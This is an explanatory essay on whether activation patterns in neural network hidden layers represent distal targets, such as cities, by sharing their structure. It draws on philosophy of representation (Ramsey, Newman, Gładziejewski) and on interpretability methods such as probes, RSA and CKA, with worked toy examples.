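# Do hidden-layer activation patterns in artificial neural networks represent distal targets by sharing their structure?

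## Hidden layers, activation patterns and the question of what they represent

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many small sums. The stages between input and output are its hidden layers, and researchers who examine trained networks often find order there that nobody designed. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed place names to Llama-2, a language model trained only on text, and found that a simple formula could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of most places from the numbers in a hidden layer.

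The layer's activations could match the cities without representing anything. If they do represent something, it might be the cities or only the words people write about cities. Many researchers nonetheless conclude that the layer represents the cities themselves, much as a map represents a terrain.

### Units, weights and activation patterns

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number at a time, called its activation. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each activation from the layer before it by a weight (the strength of the connection between the two units, which can be negative) and adds up the products. It then usually applies a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line, to the total. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) gives the example of setting every value below some threshold to zero. Without nonlinearities, a stack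 of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. Networks of the 1980s often had one hidden layer, while current ones have dozens.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is trained to predict the next word or piece of a word. Engineers choose the layout, the training goal and the rule for adjusting weights, but not what a given hidden unit will respond to, so researchers have to find that out after training.

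A very small case shows what there is to investigate. Suppose the input is two neighbouring pixels, with brightness *L* on the left and *R* on the right, each between 0 and 1, and the hidden layer has two units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 1 × *L* − 1 × *R*)
- unit 2 = max(0, 0.5 × *L* + 0.5 × *R*)

For a bright left pixel (0.8) and a dark right one (0.2), unit 1 comes to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and unit 2 to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The list (0.6, 0.5) is the layer's activation pattern, or activation vector, for that input. Three more inputs go through the same sums:

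| Input | Pixels (*L*, *R*) | Unit 1 before the threshold | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.5) |
| B | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.45) |
| C | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0, 0.5) |
| D | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.4 | (0, 0.5) |

If each unit in a layer has its own axis, every pattern is a point, and the space of all the points the layer could occupy is its activation space. As Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a layer with *n* units has a space of *n* dimensions, in which one can compare how close points are. In the toy layer, A lies at 0.6 on the first axis and 0.5 on the second. B is about 0.11 away from A, and C is 0.6 away. C and D fall on the same point although their pixels differ, because the threshold removes the difference. The layer therefore keeps some relations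 among inputs and loses others, and which ones it keeps depends on the weights. The layers that Gurnee and Tegmark probed have between 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions, which is too many to draw, but distance and direction are calculated in the same way.

Their "simple formula" is a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts some property of the input from the activation pattern. Researchers fit the probe separately, and it is not part of the network.

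### Vehicle, target and content

Philosophers who work on representation use terms for distinctions that discussions of networks often blur. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, describes a representation as a concrete item, the vehicle, that stands in for something else, the target. The vehicle must actually occur in the system. For the toy layer, the obvious candidate is the physical state of the chip when it receives input A. The point (0.6, 0.5) is a mathematical description of that state.

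Content is what the vehicle represents as true of its target, and it can be false. A map of Europe that puts Lisbon on the Mediterranean coast still has Europe as its target but misrepresents it.

Even specialists can easily confuse vehicle with content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who study the inner mechanisms of networks use the word "feature" both for a direction in activation space and for the thing in the input that the direction corresponds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could find out which directions a network uses without finding out whether any of them is about a bridge.

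The question is difficult partly because an activation pattern usually has several candidate targets. Unit 1 in the toy layer has a high value when the left pixel is brighter than the right. If the camera is pointed at a white door in a dark wall, the unit's value of 0.6 corresponds both to a step in brightness between two pixels and to the edge of the door. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the same ambiguity in the brain: a cell in the visual cortex that textbooks call an edge detector could equally represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a small element of a texture.

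In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) retell a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who considered a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog. In the case of an image network, light reflected from a dog strikes a camera's sensor, which produces a grid of pixel values that drive the hidden layer. The pixels are the proximal target, meaning the network's immediate input, and the dog is the distal target, meaning the object in the world. The activation pattern correlates with every link in this chain, so correlation alone gives no reason to pick the dog over the pixels or the light.

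If a pattern represents whatever sets it off, the network also cannot make a mistake. Suppose a horse in poor light sets off the same pattern as a dog. The pattern's content is then "dog, or horse in poor light", so the network has not mistaken the horse for a dog. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. An account on which a hidden layer can be wrong about dogs needs a reason to exclude the horse from the pattern's content, as well as a reason why the pattern represents dogs rather than pixels.

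With a language model the chain is longer, running from Lisbon to people who write about Lisbon, then to their text, and then to the hidden layer. The proximal candidate is a serious rival here. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, recovers much of the same geography from fixed word vectors, which record only how words occur together in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive geometry of this kind from regularities in language. Neither result excludes the cities as targets, because word statistics presumably depend partly on where the cities are.

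### The status question, the content question and Ramsey's challenge

The status question is what makes a state a representation at all, and the content question is why a representation has one target and not another. Facchin holds that the status question comes first logically, since a state that represents nothing has no target to argue about, and that different factors may settle the two questions.

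In the chapter *Demands on a representational theory*, the philosopher William Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish what something represents from why it is a representation at all. The needle's position depends reliably on magnetic north, which explains why its content concerns north. Explaining why the needle is a representation requires mentioning that people consult it to find their way. Somebody could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that the compass was for navigation. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, adds that some theories philosophers treat as competitors may answer different questions, and so may be compatible.

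Whether a pattern is a representation cannot be completely separated from what it represents. Describing the job of standing in for something requires mentioning that thing, and Facchin concedes that a representational role would be very hard to specify by looking only inside the system. Still, it is useful to ask which of the two questions an experiment on a hidden layer addresses. Showing that a network relies on a certain pattern to label dogs helps establish that the pattern is a representation, but leaves open whether it represents dogs or dog-like arrangements of pixels.

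Ramsey's main complaint is that researchers have neglected representational status. In the preface to *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the book that contains the compass chapter, Ramsey recalls being a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when neural networks were new and exciting there. When asked how the inner units functioned as representations, people would often shrug and reply, "what else could they be doing?"

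Ramsey's answer in the book is the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls an internal state a representation to explain, in causal or computational terms, what the state does in the system that amounts to representing. He gives the analogy of a biologist who claims that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. The biologist has described a sponge rather than a pump, though the structure may be real and important and the theory may even be correct about everything except the label.

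Scientists should not define "representation" however they like. Ramsey imagines a "representational theory of disease" in which the representations turn out to be ordinary viruses and bacteria. They would explain a lot, but calling them representations would add nothing to the explanation. Calling a state a representation also creates expectations, above all that it can misrepresent and that its misrepresenting can explain a failure. Those expectations are unjustified if the state has no such role.

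Meeting the challenge requires showing that calling a state a representation explains something that would otherwise stay unexplained. It is not enough to ask whether a system can be described in representational terms, because any system can. Even a rock can be said to "believe" that it ought to sit still. Nor does it help to ask whether a system must be described that way, because a description in terms of physics is always available in principle. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, draws out two constraints on a good answer. It should connect with the everyday idea of representation that people apply to maps and memories. It should also be neither so loose that representations turn up everywhere nor so strict that it excludes states that scientists usefully treat as representations.

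Ramsey mostly denied that the inner states of neural networks are representations, because they respond to stimuli and pass effects along, which on his view makes them relays. Poldrack argues that network states do meet the job description, because there are so many possible inputs that no system could behave intelligently without internal states that reflect the structure of the world. This is a good reason to expect mirroring in successful networks, but a weaker reason to call it representation, because Ramsey could accept that such states exist and still ask what they do. Others object to Ramsey's challenge itself. Ward notes that some philosophers deny that a scientific concept must answer to the ordinary one, and that others think stimulus-responsive states are dismissed too quickly. Ramsey also admits that applying the test takes a judgment call, and this weakness has led later writers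 to try to replace the appeal to recognition with explicit conditions.

### What "representation" means in machine learning

The way machine-learning papers use the word "representation" cannot settle any of this. Deep learning is also called "representation learning", and Williams and colleagues observe that its literature sometimes calls any intermediate activation pattern a representation, whether or not the pattern has a clear role in encoding anything.

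Baker and colleagues sort the ways several sciences use "representation" into three levels. At the weakest level, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and the two-unit layer described above represents its pixels simply because its values depend on them. At the second level, the information must bear on the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could easily use. At the third, the system must actually use the information.

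That reading is harmless for much engineering work, where people want to compare and improve internal encodings and do not care about the philosophy. But it doesn't allow a representation to be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine somebody wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer's visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, but the wearer reaches left for a cup on the right. We need more than information to say that the visual system has misrepresented the cup's position. Some interpretability researchers accept this and use a stricter definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "representation" for activation patterns that carry information about a property, that the network uses, and that could misrepresent the property.

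The word "represent" in the title *Language Models Represent Space and Time* therefore does not settle whether the models do so. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a successful probe does not imply that the model uses the information the probe finds.

The answer affects what people may claim a model has learned. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined a network trained on random routes through Manhattan. An earlier team had reconstructed a street map from the routes the network produced, found it tangled, and concluded that the network's map was far from the true one. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the network. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and when they altered the network's encoded position, its next move could change to suit the new location. The bad routes came mainly from errors in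 tracking position on the map, so judging the network by its output alone had led people to underestimate what it had learned.

Researchers can also credit a model with too much. Barenholtz notes that they have used decoding to argue that language models represent pain and emotion, and that related findings are now used in discussions of whether such models could be sentient. But averages of fixed word vectors, with no network processing the sentences, also separate descriptions of pain from closely matched controls, though less well than the language models do.

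## Structural similarity and the standard argument from it

A road map of Portugal shares a pattern of relations with the country, even though the map is flat, light and made of paper. Porto lies north of Lisbon, and the dot for Porto lies above the dot for Lisbon. People who find geography in a hidden layer are claiming this kind of similarity. The activation patterns for cities in Llama-2 may be related to one another roughly as the cities are, even though nothing in the chip that runs the model is hundreds of kilometres long.

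In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?*, O'Brien and Opie (2005) distinguish structural similarity from first-order resemblance, in which two things share a physical property such as colour or mass. They think first-order resemblance is hopeless as a general basis for representation in the brain, because the brain can represent many features that neural tissue cannot take on. Similarly, a chip does not turn red when a network running on it classifies a tomato. In second-order resemblance, only the relations among the items in one system have to mirror relations among the items in another.

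### A mapping that preserves relations

The usual definition goes back to O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*. As Facchin (2024) restates it in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, a vehicle is structurally similar to a target if and only if two things are true:

- (a) A one-to-one mapping links some constituents of the vehicle to some constituents of the target.
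- (b) There is one relation R among those vehicle constituents, and one relation G among those target constituents, such that whenever R holds between two vehicle constituents, G holds between their counterparts. In symbols, R(V₁, V₂) → G(T₁, T₂).

Because of the word "some", a map can leave out the trees, and the texture of its paper need not correspond to anything. R and G can be different kinds of relation. On a sea chart, "darker blue than" may correspond to "deeper than". But the pairing of relations has to stay the same across the whole map. A map that showed some distances by the spacing of its dots and others by their darkness would fail condition (b), and Facchin adds that it would be very hard to use.

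For a small example, take three cities on a straight road running east, at 0, 3 and 10 km. Suppose a network with two hidden units produces the following patterns when it receives their names:

| City | Position | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| West | 0 km | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Middle | 3 km | (0.3, 0.2) |
| East | 10 km | (0.9, 0.3) |

The mapping pairs each pattern with the city whose name produced it. If R is "has a lower value on unit 1 than" and G is "lies further west than", condition (b) holds for every pair. Researchers usually look at distances, which contain more information. The straight-line distance between the patterns for Middle and East is √(0.6² + 0.1²), or about 0.61, and the others follow in the same way:

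| Pair | Distance between cities | Distance between patterns |
|---|---|---|
| West and Middle | 3 km | 0.20 |
| Middle and East | 7 km | 0.61 |
| West and East | 10 km | 0.81 |

The distances have the same order in both columns, so the relation "closer together than" between pairs of patterns corresponds to the same relation between pairs of cities. But the scale varies, since a distance of 1 in activation space corresponds to 15 km between West and Middle and only about 11.5 km between Middle and East. Whether this counts as preserving structure therefore depends on the standard. Moisl (2023), in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, asks for the proportions among distances to be preserved, and the example fails that test.

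An isomorphism pairs the items of two sets one to one, with none left over, so that a relation holds among items in one set exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their counterparts in the other. The three patterns and the three cities are isomorphic if the only relation considered is the order of distances. A homomorphism lets several items share a counterpart. If a network has slightly different patterns for "Lisbon" and "Lisboa", a homomorphism can map both patterns to the same city.

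Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* uses a definition of homomorphism that the philosopher Nicholas Shea gave in 2018. A function *f* maps the vehicles onto the items in the target domain, and a relation V holds between two vehicles if and only if a relation H holds between their counterparts: V(v₁, v₂) ↔ H(*f*(v₁), *f*(v₂)). This is looser than O'Brien and Opie's definition because vehicles can share a counterpart, but stricter because the implication must hold in both directions. A map on which every line between two towns stands for a real road, but which leaves some roads out, satisfies the one-way implication from V to H. It fails Shea's condition because some towns are connected by a road but not by a line on the map.

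A function from patterns to cities cannot assign one pattern to two cities. A network that gave Paris and Rome the same pattern would be like a map with a single dot for both. Facchin treats such a dot as one way a structural similarity can get worse. The two-pixel layer had this defect because it mapped two of its four inputs to the same point.

A strict definition of structural similarity makes false representation hard to explain, because a map that puts Rome north of Paris does not preserve the relation "north of". Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, answers that homomorphism fixes only what a vehicle could represent, and that a separate mechanism, either an intention or a causal process, fixes its actual target. A representation is then false when its content does not fit its target. *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism* objects that the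 weakened homomorphism Bartels relies on does not preserve structure in the mathematical sense, and that each kind of mapping excludes at least one ordinary sort of inaccurate scientific model. Treating similarity as a matter of degree seems more practical for networks, where the match is hardly ever perfect, but it requires specifying how much similarity is enough.

Common structure is useful because it allows what Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, calls surrogative reasoning, which is reasoning about a representation to draw conclusions about the thing it depicts. Drivers do this when they measure distances on a map with a ruler. Similarly, someone who had only the three activation patterns could work out that the middle city is nearer to the western one than to the eastern one, provided they already knew that the patterns were about cities.

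### Newman's objection

The activation patterns match three people aged 20, 23 and 30 exactly as well as they match the three cities, because the differences in age are 3, 7 and 10 years. The shared structure therefore can't determine whether the patterns represent distances in kilometres or age differences in years.

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general point in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell's position, as Landini (2018) describes it in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, was that all our empirical knowledge in physics concerns structure alone. Newman objected that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, whether or not the pairs have anything in common. Given enough objects, one can always define a relation among them that has the required structure, so anyone who learns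 only that the world has a certain structure learns only how many things it contains.

Such a relation is easy to build for the three patterns. For a spoon, Mount Etna and Napoleon's hat, we can stipulate that the spoon and Etna are the "closest" pair, Etna and the hat the next closest, and the spoon and the hat the furthest apart. This ordering is a relation in the logician's sense, and the activation patterns preserve it.

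Very small examples are weak evidence even without invented relations. Any three patterns can be paired with any three cities so that their distances fall in the same order, as long as the three distances within each set all differ. The pairing matches the items left out of the shortest distance in each set, then the items left out of the longest, then the remaining two. With four items, a match is no longer guaranteed, because their six distances could come in 720 orders and there are only 24 ways to pair four patterns with four cities. A good match across thousands of places, like the one Gurnee and Tegmark found, is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. It still does not answer Newman's objection, which allows the relation to be chosen after seeing the structure.

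The usual first reply is to allow only natural relations, those that hold whether or not anybody lists them, such as distance, age or temperature. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin sets aside "unnatural" ways of carving up a vehicle on the ground that a brain is unlikely to be sensitive to them. O'Brien and Opie restrict only the vehicle's relations, which they require to be physical. This rules out the spoon and the hat. Newman had considered a reply of this sort and thought that excluding fictitious relations would not be enough. He thought its defenders would end up having to separate important relations from trivial ones, a distinction much harder to defend.

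The reply is not enough, because the difference in age between the three people is as natural a relation as distance by road. The same difficulty arises inside the network. Researchers often compare activation patterns by the angle between them, measured from the origin of activation space, rather than by straight-line distance. In the example, the angle between the patterns is about 30 degrees for West and Middle, 15 degrees for Middle and East, and 45 degrees for West and East. By this measure the middle city is closer to the eastern one, so the patterns no longer match the distances by road. Angle and distance are equally legitimate geometrical relations. Choosing between them requires knowing which one affects what the network does next.

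Those who think the patterns represent cities have a good answer to the case of the ages. In a real experiment nobody is free to choose the mapping, because the pattern for Lisbon is the one the network produces when it receives the word "Lisbon". People's ages play no part in producing it. But this answer relies on a causal connection to select the target, with structure filling in the details, much as Bartels proposed. The causal connection also doesn't rule out the text about the cities as a rival target, and that text has the right structure too if the names of neighbouring cities appear in similar sentences.

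This qualifies a claim in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that would otherwise solve Fodor's disjunction problem. Facchin argues there that the content of a structural representation is neither disjunctive nor indeterminate, because a one-to-one mapping gives each constituent of the vehicle exactly one counterpart. That is true once something has determined which domain the vehicle is mapped to. Among cities, the pattern (0.3, 0.2) can correspond only to Middle, but the one-to-one requirement does not determine whether the vehicle is mapped to cities or to ages.

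### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Similarity is also symmetric. If the activation patterns resemble the cities, then the cities resemble the patterns to the same degree, yet nobody thinks the cities represent the patterns. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same objection about pictures, noting that a painting may represent the Duke of Wellington without the Duke representing the painting. A theory of structural representation therefore needs something besides similarity.

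Paweł Gładziejewski proposed a list of conditions in 2015 and 2016 that Facchin describes as the standard analysis. A road map in the hands of a driver going from Lisbon to Porto meets all four:

1. **Structural similarity.** The dots and lines on the map stand in the same pattern of relations as the towns and roads.
2. **Action guidance.** The similarity guides the driver, whose chance of arriving depends on how good it is. If the printer has swapped two junctions, the driver takes a wrong turn.
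3. **Decouplability.** The map can do this while the roads are not acting on it or on the driver, who could plan the whole journey at a kitchen table in Buenos Aires.
4. **Error detection.** A driver who follows the map with care and keeps reaching dead ends can conclude that the map is wrong.

Action guidance explains why a map represents the roads rather than the reverse, since drivers consult maps to deal with roads and rarely do the opposite. It also explains why accuracy matters, though only up to a point, because a full-scale map of Portugal would be perfectly accurate but too large to use.

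Decouplability requires that the map be able to guide someone's planning while it is disconnected from the roads, not just that it still exist in a drawer. An ordinary thermometer fails this requirement because it stops guiding people about a room's temperature once they carry it outside. Facchin treats error detection as a consequence of action guidance in any sufficiently complex system, since repeated failure is evidence of a bad map. But one could build a simple robot that steers by an internal map and cannot detect that the map is wrong.

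Facchin reads the four conditions as an answer to the status question, which makes them a direct response to Ramsey's challenge. As Artiga lays it out, the reasoning behind them is an argument from analogy. Maps are a clear case of representation, and people navigate with them by exploiting a structural correspondence. If a mechanism in a brain exploits such a correspondence in a similar way, there is as much reason to say that it represents as there is for a map. Artiga uses "structuralism" for the view that such a mechanism is a clear case of representation because it uses a structural correspondence, and cites Gualtiero Piccinini's description of this view as an "emerging consensus" about representation in cognitive science.

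The analogy with hidden layers is imperfect because a road map is a single object with all its dots present at once, while a hidden layer has only one activation pattern at a time. The relations that mirror those among the cities hold among patterns that occur on different occasions. Philosophers disagree about whether a collection of such patterns can be a representational vehicle.

### From NETtalk to state-space semantics

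The idea that hidden layers have this kind of structure became prominent through NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, showed it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. The network had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Each letter switched on one input unit, and the output units stood mainly for features of articulation, such as whether a sound is voiced and where in the mouth a speaker makes it.

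The network Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95% of the sounds right on the thousand most common English words. On average, each input strongly activated about a fifth of its hidden units. A few units had an obvious function, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked at whole patterns. They grouped the patterns by letter and sound, separating the *c* in "cat" from the *c* in "cell", and averaged each group, which gave them 79 lists of 80 numbers. A hierarchical cluster analysis then joined lists that were close together in activation space into small groups, and the small groups into larger ones, until all the lists belonged to a single tree.

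The main division in the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Within these groups, the vowels were arranged mainly by letter, and the consonants more by how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail. Because the arrangement recurred across networks, it probably reflects the task rather than an accident of one network's training.

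It is less clear what the arrangement reflected. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had chosen an output code that describes vowels largely by features such as height (how high the tongue sits) and consonants by features such as voicing. A network trained to produce such different outputs for vowels and consonants could be expected to separate them in its hidden layer. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* reports an analysis in which the code for the sounds contained no articulatory features. The main division was still between vowels and consonants, and the network also appeared to have arranged the vowels by height and place of articulation. Consistent with this, when it made mistakes it tended to substitute vowels that were similar in these respects. But the analysis also showed that place of articulation, and to some extent vowel height, was already largely present in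 the simple correspondences between vowels and their spellings, so the network may have learned about spelling rather than about how the mouth produces vowels. The dispute over whether Llama-2 has learned about cities or about the words around their names is similar.

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed state-space semantics, a general theory of content for such networks. It holds that a pattern gets its content from its position in activation space relative to the other patterns. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, summarises the theory as claiming that relations among the states of a successfully trained network reflect relevant relations in its task domain, and that the network's processing is sensitive to those relations, which is why its behaviour suits the task. On this theory, NETtalk's pattern for a hard *c* would mean what it does partly because it lies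 among the other consonants and far from the vowels. Two networks with completely different weights could then have the same contents, which fits what Sejnowski and Rosenberg saw in their three trees.

Simms (2004), in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, notes that philosophers do not typically classify state-space semantics as a resemblance theory, although it can be read as one. On that reading, it needs to answer Newman's objection. A pattern's position among other patterns cannot make it represent a consonant if the whole arrangement would fit some unrelated domain equally well.

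O'Brien and Opie state the resemblance explicitly. Their example is a network that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell designed in 2000 to sort colours. Each input is a reflectance spectrum, 61 numbers for how much light a coloured card reflects at 5-nanometre intervals from 400 to 700 nanometres. Three hidden units feed five output units, one each for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. Laakso and Cottrell used 523 such spectra, and the network matched normal human judgements more than 90% of the time. O'Brien and Opie trained a series of these networks themselves. Because the networks had only three hidden units, they could plot the whole activation space, and they found that the patterns for the five colours fell in separate regions that flat planes could divide.

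Other researchers had already explained a network's success by this kind of separation. O'Brien and Opie add that the patterns collectively resemble the domain, because the similarities and differences among the patterns correspond to those among the spectra. On their view, this resemblance justifies interpreting the patterns as representations at all. The patterns are physical states, so distances in activation space reflect physical relations among the patterns.

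O'Brien and Opie also have a serious reservation about the patterns, which they call "the products, not the source, of processing". They accept that relations among the patterns matter for later layers. But the weights between the input and the hidden layer determine which pattern each spectrum produces, so the content of the pattern cannot have guided that step. O'Brien and Opie therefore also looked for a resemblance in the weights. In networks trained only on reds, greens and blues, they plotted the 61 weights leading into each of the three hidden units. In the example they describe as typical, the weights into one unit rose and fell like the average red spectrum, those into another like the average green, and those into the third like the average blue.

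The colour network is a clear example of structural similarity, but it is of little help in deciding what a network represents, because its input already consists of measurements of the cards' surfaces. Patterns that share the structure of the input will therefore share the structure of the cards too, and the experiment cannot show which of the two they represent.

Townsend tested how general such findings are by analysing a much wider range of small networks. Those that categorised colours consistently developed arrangements that matched the structure of human colour judgements. In those that categorised faces, however, the relations among categories could differ from one network to another, and sometimes seemed artificial rather than like anything a person would recognise as facial similarity. A network can evidently succeed at a task without developing an arrangement that mirrors the domain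 as people see it, so researchers have to check for one in each case.

### The argument in five premises

To get from findings like these to the conclusion that a network represents part of the world, one needs several further claims that people often leave unstated. A reconstruction of the full argument has five premises:

1. A structure-preserving mapping exists between items in the network and items in some domain.
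2. A vehicle in the network bears the structure.
3. The network exploits the similarity.
4. In doing so, the vehicle plays the role of a representation and not merely that of a detector.
5. The domain that the vehicle represents is distal.

The conclusion is that the network represents something in the world beyond its input, and does so at least partly by sharing that thing's structure. Each premise can be false while the ones before it are true. A mapping might exist only in a researcher's plot, with no physical state that has the structure. A physical state might have the structure but go unused by the rest of the network. The network might use the state only as a thermostat uses its metal strip, or might represent only pixels or word statistics. The second, third and fourth premises bear mainly on the status question, and the fifth on the content question. Because of Newman's objection,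 the structure will match a great many distal things, so the fifth premise has to pick out the right one.

No single author makes the argument in this form, and not everyone who supplies a part of it would accept the whole. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found an arrangement of the kind the first premise requires. O'Brien and Opie claim a full structural resemblance for the colour network, and Churchland asserts the mapping for successfully trained networks in general. O'Brien and Opie are also the clearest about vehicles, insisting that activation patterns are physical objects with physical relations among them. Facchin denies the equivalent claim about brains, arguing in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that single neurons, neural maps and activation spaces all fail to meet Gładziejewski's conditions.

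Churchland's state-space semantics commits him to the view that networks exploit structural similarity, because it holds that a network's processing responds to relations among its states. O'Brien and Opie would accept this only for processing after the hidden layer. Simms doubts that a second-order resemblance among activation patterns can give content any causal role.

The fourth premise draws most on Ramsey and Gładziejewski, who both argue that structural representations do a job that detectors do not. Ramsey, however, mostly declined to call the inner states of neural networks representations. O'Brien and Opie illustrate second-order resemblance with a mercury thermometer, in which the length of the column varies systematically with the temperature. This makes structural representations harder to distinguish from detectors, because a thermometer is also the textbook example of a detector.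 Artiga reports that several philosophers have concluded that detectors are structural representations, and thinks that this follows on some definitions of "using" a structure but not on others.

O'Brien and Opie usually write of the "task domain", a phrase that could cover the coloured cards, their spectra or the categories the network has to output. Moisl is much more explicit that the activations represent distal targets. On Moisl's account, the similarity structure of neural activations reflects that of objects outside the mind, and this makes the activations "about" the external world without any outside interpreter. In Moisl's example, a network learns to reproduce 144-pixel images of the 26 letters of the alphabet after passing them through a smaller hidden layer. A cluster analysis of the hidden patterns gives a tree similar to the one for the images.

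Moisl explains this result by comparing the network to principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data into fewer dimensions. Compressing the letters from 144 dimensions to 50 leaves their tree unchanged, while compressing them to three changes it substantially. The comparison is helpful, but it undercuts the claim about the external world. Such compression preserves distances among lists of pixel values, whatever the pixels depict, and the tree that the hidden layer matches is a tree of the network's own inputs. The method would equally preserve the distances among 26 randomly drawn shapes that belonged to no alphabet.

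## How structure-preserving mappings are found in hidden layers, and how the methods mislead

Cluster trees like those for NETtalk and Moisl's alphabet network show that a hidden layer has some structure, but readers have to judge by eye how well that structure matches anything else. Testing the argument's first premise, that a structure-preserving mapping exists, requires measuring that match. Researchers have several measures to choose from, but each can give a misleadingly high score.

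### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by comparing distances. Neuroscientists use it to relate brain recordings to one another and to computer models. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, describes the procedure for brain scans, and the steps for a hidden layer are the same:

1. Present a set of items, such as city names, and record the layer's activation pattern for each.
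2. Calculate the distance between every pair of patterns. With *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers usually lay the distances out in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Draw up the same kind of table for the other side of the comparison, which may be a second network, a brain region or the target domain, and calculate how strongly the two sets of distances correlate.

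The three cities on a straight road are 3, 7 and 10 km apart, and the distances between their patterns are 0.20, 0.61 and 0.81. The usual (Pearson) correlation is based on how far each value lies from the average of its own set. The road distances differ from their average by −3.67, 0.33 and 3.33, and the pattern distances from theirs by −0.338, 0.070 and 0.268. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives about 2.16. The largest sum possible, given how much each set varies, is about 2.17. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a correlation of 0.99.

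That is close to the maximum of 1, but it comes from only three distances. Three patterns can be paired with three cities in six ways, and this pairing gives the highest score. A network that assigned the same patterns to the city names at random would get the same score one time in six.

The score also depends on how one measures distance. The correlation falls to about 0.44 if one uses the angle between patterns instead of the straight-line distance. Neuroscientists often prefer a measure related to the angle because it ignores the overall strength of the activity, but Kieval notes that nobody has settled whether this is the right choice. Results also depend on which measurements researchers include. Kieval discusses a study of the human inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, in which the distinction between faces and bodies faded as researchers included more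 small volumes of tissue, and had almost vanished at 10,000. The extra tissue may only have added noise, but researchers who keep selecting measurements until the expected structure appears are no longer testing whether it is there.

RSA uses only distances, so it ignores which units are active and how many there are. This lets researchers compare a layer of 80 units with a brain or a road map, but it also means the score contains no information about what produced the distances.

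### Linear probes and centred kernel alignment

A linear probe can succeed where RSA fails. Written out in full, its weighted sum is:

predicted value = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Each *h* is the activation of one unit. The researcher chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* that bring the predictions closest to the true values for a set of training items. For the three cities, 15 × unit 1 − 20 × unit 2 + 2.5 gives positions of exactly 0, 3 and 10 km.

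This perfect fit is worthless as evidence, because a probe with three adjustable numbers can fit any three positions. If somebody shuffled the cities along the road, different weights would recover the false positions just as exactly. Similarly, a probe on a layer with 4,096 units can generally fit any list of up to 4,097 values. Researchers therefore keep the weights small and test the probe on items they did not use to fit it.

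A probe uses only one weighted sum of the layer's activations. If longitude accounts for 1% of the variation among patterns and spelling for the other 99%, a probe might still recover longitude very well, while RSA would give the layer a low score as a map. A linear probe can also miss a property that the layer encodes only nonlinearly.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the main tools for comparing two networks. It starts from similarities between items. For each pair of items, one multiplies their two activation patterns unit by unit and adds up the products, having first subtracted each unit's average activation. This gives one square table per network, *K* for the first and *L* for the second. In the linear version, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, set out in matrix form, the score is:

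CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × √Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two tables. The denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1. If we treat the positions of the three cities as a layer with a single unit, its CKA with the activation patterns is 0.997. This score deserves as little trust as the correlation of 0.99.

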